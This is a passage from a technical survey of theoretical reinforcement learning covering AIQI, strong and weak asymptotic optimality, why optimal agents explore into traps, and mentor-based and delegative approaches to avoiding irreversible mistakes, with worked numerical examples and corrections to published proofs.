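The test supports exploring for information in a large, mostly empty space, but it provides little evidence about strong optimality. BayesExp, which is deterministic and cannot be strongly optimal in all computable environments, did just as well. The six-step limit, far below the effective horizon of 459, also ruled out the long expeditions that the proof relies on.

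### An agent that predicts its own returns

Inq, AIXI, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all use models of the environment. In practice, most reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns a policy or the value of its actions directly from experience. Kim and Lee constructed AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments. Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action.

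For each available action, AIQI predicts the discounted reward it will receive over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. It takes the action with the highest prediction with probability 1 − τ, and a random action otherwise. It does not simulate the environment or plan. The prediction already reflects how AIQI will act afterwards.

The agent doesn't learn the true return for a step until H steps have passed. AIQI therefore uses N predictors in turn, with N at least as large as H, so that each predictor receives the true return for its previous prediction before it makes another. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture over many possible rules for predicting returns.

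Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that, with probability 1, any excess of its value gap over ε tends to zero. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, its predictions become correct for its own behaviour. Because the agent takes every action with probability at least τ divided by the number of actions, its predictions also become correct for short deviations from its usual plan. From then on, changing a single action can raise its value by at most a small amount δ. Changing the action at every step can raise it by at most δ/(1 − γ), plus a small remainder for rewards in the distant future.

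The theorem requires

- τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10;
- M ≥ 10/(ε(1 − γ));
- H long enough that later rewards carry at most ε(1 − γ)/10 of the weight;
- N ≥ H + ln(5/ε)/ln(1/γ).

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, AIQI can take one random step in 10,000, and it needs 10,000 levels of return, a return horizon of 917 steps and 1,307 predictors. The guarantee takes effect very late. The proof relies on random actions alone to try out plans of up to 391 steps, so with two actions it requires a prediction error below about 10^(−1,682).

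Kim and Lee also built a computable version for small games such as Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker. They set N equal to H, which leaves out the extra steps the theorem requires, so the guarantee does not apply to this version.

Constant exploration also prevents full convergence. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, an agent with τ = 0.0001 pulls the bad arm with a probability of at least 0.00005 at every step, so its value gap never falls below 0.00005. This loss is small, but regret grows linearly, by at least 50 every million steps. Inq avoids this because it stops exploring when there is nothing left to learn. Kim and Lee suggest studying AIQI with more sophisticated exploration, such as the kind used by information-seeking agents.

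AIQI can also draw wrong conclusions from another policy's experience. Suppose each round has two steps. Taking action a twice gives a reward of 1, taking a and then b gives 0, and starting with b gives 0.3. If an earlier policy often started with a but followed it with another a only 15 per cent of the time, AIQI learns that starting with a is worth about 0.15. When AIQI takes over, it starts with b, although an agent that understood the environment would get 1 in every round. Kim and Lee use a similar example to show that AIQI is not self-optimising, whereas AIXI is self-optimising whenever any policy can be. The mistake is temporary if the conditions of their theorem hold, because AIQI's random actions could have produced the same finite history.

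### A class that contains the agent

Inq needs the true environment to be in its class. AIQI must meet a harder condition, known as a grain of truth. At least one rule in its mixtures must correctly predict AIQI's own returns in the true environment. Those returns depend on what AIQI does, which depends on its predictions, which depend on the rules in the mixtures.

Using the class of all computable rules may not solve the problem, because the class may not contain the rule that predicts AIQI's returns. No program can compute a Bayesian mixture over the whole class, so AIQI's behaviour, and therefore that rule, may not be computable. Adding the rule to the class would change the mixture, which would change the behaviour the rule has to predict.

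The same problem arises when several agents try to predict one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the regress in which one agent predicts a second, which is predicting the first, and so on. The known solution is a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. If AIQI's class contains every rule that a program with access to the oracle can estimate, then AIQI is itself such a program, and the correct rule is in the class. This works only if AIQI can choose at random between equally good actions.

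Under this condition, Kim and Lee extend their result to several interacting AIQI agents. The agents' policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

Kim and Lee also repair an earlier result about Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI has one mixture over environments and another over policies, and uses the second to predict its own future actions. It then takes the action with the highest value, assuming it will behave as predicted afterwards. According to Kim and Lee, the original proof of asymptotic optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They prove ε-optimality without those assumptions, provided that Self-AIXI also takes random actions at a constant rate and its class of policies includes its own policy. How small ε can be depends on the rate of exploration.

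*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) still builds on the original result. It describes Self-AIXI as converging to AIXI's behaviour and so keeping AIXI's optimality in the limit. But even if Self-AIXI does converge, that would not make it asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because AIXI itself is not.

### How close a deterministic policy can get

AIQI only has to come within ε of the optimum. Kim and Lee remark that the 2011 theorem rules out a deterministic policy that does the same for any ε below 1/4. Their claim is correct, but the 2011 proof supports it only for ε below 1/8. In the up/down environments, the earlier deterministic policy that tests for the hidden reward with 29 *downs* after every doubling of time is a counterexample to the proof's argument for larger ε. Its gap rises only to about 0.13 at the start of each late test, so it is strongly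 ε-optimal in this family for ε = 0.13.

A different family of environments, which is in neither paper, proves the claim and more. *Up* always gives a reward of 1/2. *Down* gives 0, followed by 459 more steps without reward whatever the agent does, and then the agent can choose again. In one environment this never changes, but each of the others has a step T, and taking *down* once at T or later gives a reward of 1 on that step and every step after it.

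Suppose a deterministic policy keeps playing *down* in the environment that never changes. Each time it is about to play *down*, it faces 460 steps without reward, and its gap is at least 0.495. If it instead stops playing *down*, some other environment has the better reward appear after its last attempt. The policy never finds this reward and has a gap of 1/2 from then on. With longer delays, the same argument rules out every ε below 1/2.

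A stochastic policy can avoid both failures by playing *down* with probability 1/t at step t until it finds the better reward. Its gap before each choice is small because it will probably play *up*. If it plays *down* and the delay begins, the gap is also small because no action can shorten the delay.

### Horizons that keep growing

The results for Inq and AIQI both require a bounded horizon. For Inq, Cohen and colleagues prove that predictions about the next k steps become correct for every fixed k, but this does not imply that they become correct if k grows with time. If the prediction error for the next k steps at time t were k/t, for example, then at step 1,000,000 an agent with a horizon of 459 steps would have an error of about 0.05 per cent, and an agent whose horizon had grown to 9,200 steps would have an error of about 0.9 per cent. An agent whose horizon always equalled its age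 would always have an error of 100 per cent. Real environments do not follow a single formula like this, and some may take so long to learn that even a slowly growing horizon extends beyond what the agent can predict accurately.

Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they have no proof. They also ask whether Inq, or a modified version of it, might work for more far-sighted agents. Kim and Lee leave the matter open, because they extend their theorem beyond geometric discounting only to weights that fall faster than some geometric sequence, which again keeps the horizon bounded. They also limit AIQI to an average of at most ε/10 random actions in every 1/(1 − γ) steps, so an agent whose horizon kept growing would have to reduce its exploration rate towards zero.

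The question of convergence along individual histories still seems to be open. Convergence in mean is possible with a growing horizon, at least in deterministic environments, where Thompson sampling achieves it under any discount function.

The bounded horizon also limits what strong optimality can imply about regret. Leike and colleagues' regret theorem generally covers ordinary communicating decision processes only if the horizon grows, and Inq's proof excludes growing horizons.

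Inq can therefore meet the strong standard and still have linear regret in the earlier example with a seven-step walk and γ = 0.9, where staying at home has the highest discounted value. A fully informed agent would eventually make the walk with the weights exp(−√t)/√t, but nobody has shown that Inq's gap closes under those weights.

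## Irreversible mistakes under each standard, 2020 to 2026

Even a strongly optimal agent such as Inq can permanently ruin its prospects, after which no policy could do better than the one it follows. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that such an agent still satisfies asymptotic optimality. They consider the standard unsuitable wherever some errors are irreparable, since a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

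Asymptotic optimality also gives an agent a reason to enter traps. For any action, even jumping off a cliff, some computable environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen but makes the highest possible reward available only after the agent next tries that action. An agent that never jumps again fails to meet the standard in that environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes how one of its three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

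Regret does record the loss, but no policy can keep worst-case regret sublinear in the heaven-and-hell pair. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) states that algorithms with sublinear regret in broad classes of trap-free environments tend to enter every trap they meet, because they explore at random.

### Why a strongly optimal agent tries everything

In a 2020 paper, revised in 2021, Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and the true environment μ contains no heaven, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. "No heaven" means that, with probability 1, the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1.

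An event is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a situation that a program can recognise from the history, and that occurs infinitely often;
- a computable deterministic policy;
- a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0,

such that following the policy for k steps from any occurrence of the situation causes the event with a probability above ε. If no such combination exists, the event becomes inaccessible.

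Suppose the agent keeps coming to the edge of a cliff, where a step forward wrecks it with probability 1/2, and that it steps forward n − 1 times, survives, and never steps forward again. Let ν be an environment that behaves like μ until the nth step forward and gives a reward of 1 from that step on. This environment is computable because n is a constant. The agent sees the same rewards in ν as in μ, so its value in ν stays clearly below 1. The chance that it will step forward later adds nothing in the limit, because that chance goes to zero on a history where it never does. But the optimal value in ν is 1 every time the agent stands at the edge, so the gap between the two values does not close, which contradicts strong optimality.

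The agent must therefore keep stepping forward as long as it keeps coming to the edge. Its chance of surviving 20 such steps is about one in a million.

The argument extends to plans of any length by induction. If the agent carries out the first step of a plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from completing the first two. The environment might give its reward only after the second step, so the agent must take that step too.

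The printed proof then multiplies the agent's chance of avoiding the event by 1 − ε for each completed plan. This step is invalid because an agent can abandon a plan when it sees a warning. Suppose the first step turns on a red or a green light, and the second step is fatal only after red. An agent that abandons the plan at every red light can complete it infinitely often without harm. The theorem still holds here, because "a red light has just come on" is also a recurring situation, and the agent must try the next step from there too. The same argument repairs the proof for any event that a program can recognise once it has happened.

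### Destroyed or incapacitated

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent will either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of capacity before it lost the ability to destroy itself. They compare this to mental hospitals, where even a pen gives people that ability.

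The theorem does not prove any such loss, because destruction can become inaccessible to an agent that is not incapacitated in the ordinary sense. If someone builds a fence along the cliff, the fall becomes inaccessible, but the agent can still do everything else. The definition also requires a fixed ε. If engineers keep strengthening a robot so that the most dangerous thing it can do at step t wrecks it with probability 1/t, its destruction counts as inaccessible, even though the robot would almost certainly wreck itself eventually if it kept trying.

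The theorem also sets no deadline, and it applies to harmless and useful events as much as to disasters. If an agent can either build a fence or walk off a cliff, whichever it does first may rule out the other. The theorem does show that a strongly optimal agent cannot forever avoid a recognisable, recurring danger that stays within its reach.

Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable that AIXI can stop exploring once it expects more loss than gain.

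### A gap in the theorem for weak optimality

The second theorem concerns weakly optimal agents and replaces "infinitely often" with "regularly", which means on a positive share of all steps. Under this theorem, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an agent will step off the cliff if it comes to the cliff only at steps that are powers of two.

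The proof works for events that a single action can cause. For longer plans, the induction shows only that the agent reaches the last step infinitely often. This does not contradict weak optimality, which allows infinitely many large gaps if they are rare enough.

A counterexample not in the paper uses geometric discounting with γ = 0.9. *Up* always gives a reward of 1/2 and *down* always gives 0, and the event is eight *downs* in a row. The agent normally plays *up*. With probability 1/t it starts a burst of log t random actions, but it always plays *up* after seven *downs* in a row. If it receives an unexpected reward, it switches permanently to BayesExp.

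This agent is weakly optimal. Even if the eighth *down* led to a reward of 1 forever, the plan would be worth only 0.9^7, or about 0.48, at its start, while playing *up* is worth 0.5. The agent therefore loses nothing by never playing eight *downs* in a row, although it could at any time. A strongly optimal agent has to play the eighth, because it reaches the seventh *down* infinitely often and the next one might then be worth 1. A short-sighted agent that is only weakly optimal can thus avoid some dangers if they take long enough to reach.

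### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that lets a mentor explore for it. At each step, Mentee either chooses the action itself or defers to the mentor. It keeps one posterior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. The more it expects to learn by following the mentor for the next few steps, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it maximises expected reward, as AIXI does.

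Cohen and colleagues prove two results for bounded horizons, provided that the prior has finite entropy and includes both the true environment and the mentor's policy. With probability 1, the chance of deferring goes to zero, and

lim inf (value of Mentee − value of the mentor's policy) ≥ 0.

Like Inq, Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. Once it has learned all it can from the mentor, it can correctly predict how much reward the mentor's policy would get, and it does at least as well. It may do better, because it also searches its own model for better plans.

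Both values start from the history that Mentee has produced, so this guarantee also does not account for past losses. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that a wrong generalisation could still lead it into a trap when it acts alone. This can happen on the first step, where the formula limits the probability of deferring to π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645, so Mentee makes its first choice alone at least 35 per cent of the time. If that choice is between heaven and hell, Mentee can end up in hell and still satisfy both theorems.

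The experiments placed Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and a trap gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than those three agents and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

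None of those three had a mentor, so the experiment shows how much advice about traps helps but provides little evidence about Mentee's rule for when to ask. Mentee's list of possible mentor policies also included the mentor's actual policy.

### Regret with an adviser

Kosoy measures losses from the first step, so the loss from falling into a trap counts in full. Her agent is given the states, the actions, the rewards and N hypotheses, each of which combines a finite Markov decision process with a policy for the adviser. At any step the agent can delegate to the adviser and observe the action it takes. The adviser must never take an action that reduces the best value attainable in the long run, and it must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε.

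The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling over these hypotheses and drops any that become very improbable. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them. If not, the agent delegates to the adviser.

In the heaven-and-hell pair, the adviser takes action *a* under one hypothesis and action *b* under the other, so neither action passes the check. The agent delegates to the adviser once and reaches heaven.

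Kosoy defines regret as the optimal discounted value at the start minus the agent's, both between 0 and 1. For γ close enough to 1, this regret is less than

C · (N^6 · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

under every hypothesis. Here C is a constant, A is the number of actions, and τ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. The number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on the share of reward lost falls to a tenth, and the agent needs about ten times as many delegations.

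The bound is loose. Even if C is 1, with ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 10, it falls below the trivial limit of 1 only when the horizon exceeds about 300 million steps. The agent's settings also depend on γ, so the result applies to a different agent for each horizon.

Kosoy's adviser can be much worse than the agent eventually becomes. In a bandit, where every action is safe, an adviser that picks arms at random meets both conditions. An agent that always delegated to it would never do better than random, so the agent must sometimes choose arms itself to meet the regret bound.

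### Averaging over a prior

Kosoy's proof first bounds the average regret over the N hypotheses, then multiplies that bound by N to cover the worst one. The average regret, with each environment weighted by its prior probability, is called the Bayesian regret.

Bayesian regret, the average over a prior, can be far smaller than worst-case regret. In the class of locks with codes of every length, any policy loses about 760,000 on some lock in a million steps. Suppose the prior gives all n-bit codes together a weight of 2^(−n), divided equally among them. An agent that types every string in order of length opens all locks with codes of up to 15 bits within a million steps. Longer codes have a total weight of only 2^(−15), so they add at most about 31 to the Bayesian regret, which is at most about 243 in total. Over m steps, it grows roughly with the square of log m.

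If a policy has sublinear regret in every environment of a countable class, its Bayesian regret is sublinear under any prior. This is because all but a small share of the prior's weight lies on finitely many environments, where the loss per step goes to zero, and the loss per step in the remaining environments is at most 1.

Averaging regret over a prior does not solve the problem of traps. Suppose one action leads to heaven and the other to hell. If both arrangements are equally likely, every policy has a Bayesian regret of m/2. If the prior gives 99 per cent to one of them, the best policy still has a Bayesian regret of m/100, which is linear in m. This prior makes the agent less likely to fall into the trap, but the agent still cannot learn which action is safe before it has to choose.

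A prior can also help an agent learn faster. With ten states, ten actions and known rewards, there are 10^100 deterministic decision processes, so a bound that grows with a power of the number of environments is useless. If the class has no traps, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling has a bound that depends instead on the prior's entropy multiplied by the prediction dimension. The entropy is at most about 230 nats in this example, and less if the prior favours simple environments. The prediction dimension is the largest number of tests an agent could make in a row without earlier results settling the next one. It is always smaller than the number of environments and never exceeds the number of state-action pairs, which is 100 here.

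### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

With finitely many states, an agent can eventually ask a mentor about each one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider situations that may never recur exactly, represented as points in n-dimensional space. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of avoiding one altogether. The agent never observes payoffs, and its only feedback is what the mentor would do, which it learns by asking.

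The agent relies on local generalisation to learn about new situations. If it takes the action the mentor recommended in another situation, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action in the current situation by at most L times the distance between the two situations. In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer.

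This assumption alone is not enough. For any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the worst-case regret goes to 1, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections and choose the safe action in each independently. With L = 1, 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections receive no question, and the agent can only guess in those. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, each with an average 0.000025 chance of catastrophe, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or roughly one in 80,000.

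The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are never catastrophic. The algorithm predicts the mentor's action and asks for help at random steps, which improves its predictions and keeps mistakes rare. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the predicted action.

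With one dimension and L = 1, and ignoring logarithms and other constants, the agent in the 2025 version asks the mentor at about 32,000 of a million steps. It disagrees with the mentor about 32 times, losing at most 0.001 each time, so its total regret is about 0.03. In the 2024 version, total regret is about 0.01, but the agent asks about 100,000 questions. In both versions, total regret goes to zero as T grows, not just regret per step.

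Plaut and colleagues then extend the result to decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible transitions and no resets. The same algorithm works unchanged because its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including one built from transition probabilities. The agent and the mentor start in the same state but then follow separate trajectories, so the regret includes any advantage the mentor gains by reaching better states. The regret grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the number of questions is also sublinear.

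The exponent approaches 1 quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret per step after a million steps is about 3 per cent in one dimension and about 53 per cent in ten. In ten dimensions, it falls to 1 per cent only after 10^44 steps. The algorithm learns only from the mentor's actions, not from rewards, so unlike Mentee and Kosoy's agent, it cannot discover a policy better than the mentor's.

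### Comparing an agent with variants of itself

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) drops the optimal policy as the standard for judging agents. It considers agents that must keep learning forever in a world too large to model, where they never return to earlier states. The agent has a fixed set Π of simple policies and a learning rule that chooses one of them at each step. A deviation φ systematically changes these choices, for example by replacing every one of them with the same fixed policy.

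For T steps, the deviation regret is

(1/T) · Σ_t (return from h_t with φ − return from h_t without φ),

where h_t is the history that the agent has actually reached at step t, and each return is the expected discounted reward over the next H steps. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if this regret vanishes for each of them in every environment. For fixed policies, this means that no policy in Π would have done better on average over the situations the agent found itself in.

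Deviation regret is closer to weak asymptotic optimality than to ordinary regret. Both start each comparison from the agent's own history and average over time, but deviation regret compares the agent only with the chosen deviations. Since no deviation can do better than the optimal policy, any weakly asymptotically optimal agent with the same geometric discounting also meets this standard, apart from a small error for rewards beyond H.

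Deviation regret therefore also fails to detect traps. An agent in hell has no deviation regret, because every deviation from there earns nothing. Bowling and Elelimy accept the related objection that the measure does not rank agents, since two agents reach different histories and so face different comparisons. They recommend it for judging whether an agent adapts well to its circumstances, and they expect benchmarks to keep using expected return.

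They also consider the objection that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned. They answer that the agent can estimate this from its own experience if it acts randomly enough to sometimes take the deviation's actions. But this again obliges the agent to test actions that may be fatal. A designer can avoid this by leaving every policy that uses such an action out of Π, but must then know about the danger in advance.

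### Where mistakes can be undone

A guarantee relative to a mentor is weak if the mentor performs badly. In the bandit whose arms have means of 0.6 and 0.4, a mentor that always pulls the worse arm loses 200,000 in expected reward over a million steps, compared with always pulling the better arm. An agent that copies the mentor exactly has no regret relative to the mentor, but an agent that explores for itself can keep its loss to about 34. If every arm stays available, there is no reason to give up that advantage or take up a mentor's time.

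The requirement to try everything is much less worrying in recoverable environments, where a failed test loses some reward but the agent's regret is still sublinear under suitable discounting. Asymptotic optimality then guarantees that the agent will not overlook a better policy forever just because nobody has shown it one, which no comparison with a mentor can guarantee.

People can sometimes make an environment recoverable, for instance with a simulator or regular resets. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. The child can then explore freely and should learn enough to recognise more serious dangers later.

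Plaut and colleagues doubt that training in a simulator is enough for very general agents, which will face real-world situations that no training environment contained. Mistakes are reversible only while the agent is in the simulator, and what it learns there protects it later only if the real dangers resemble the simulated ones.
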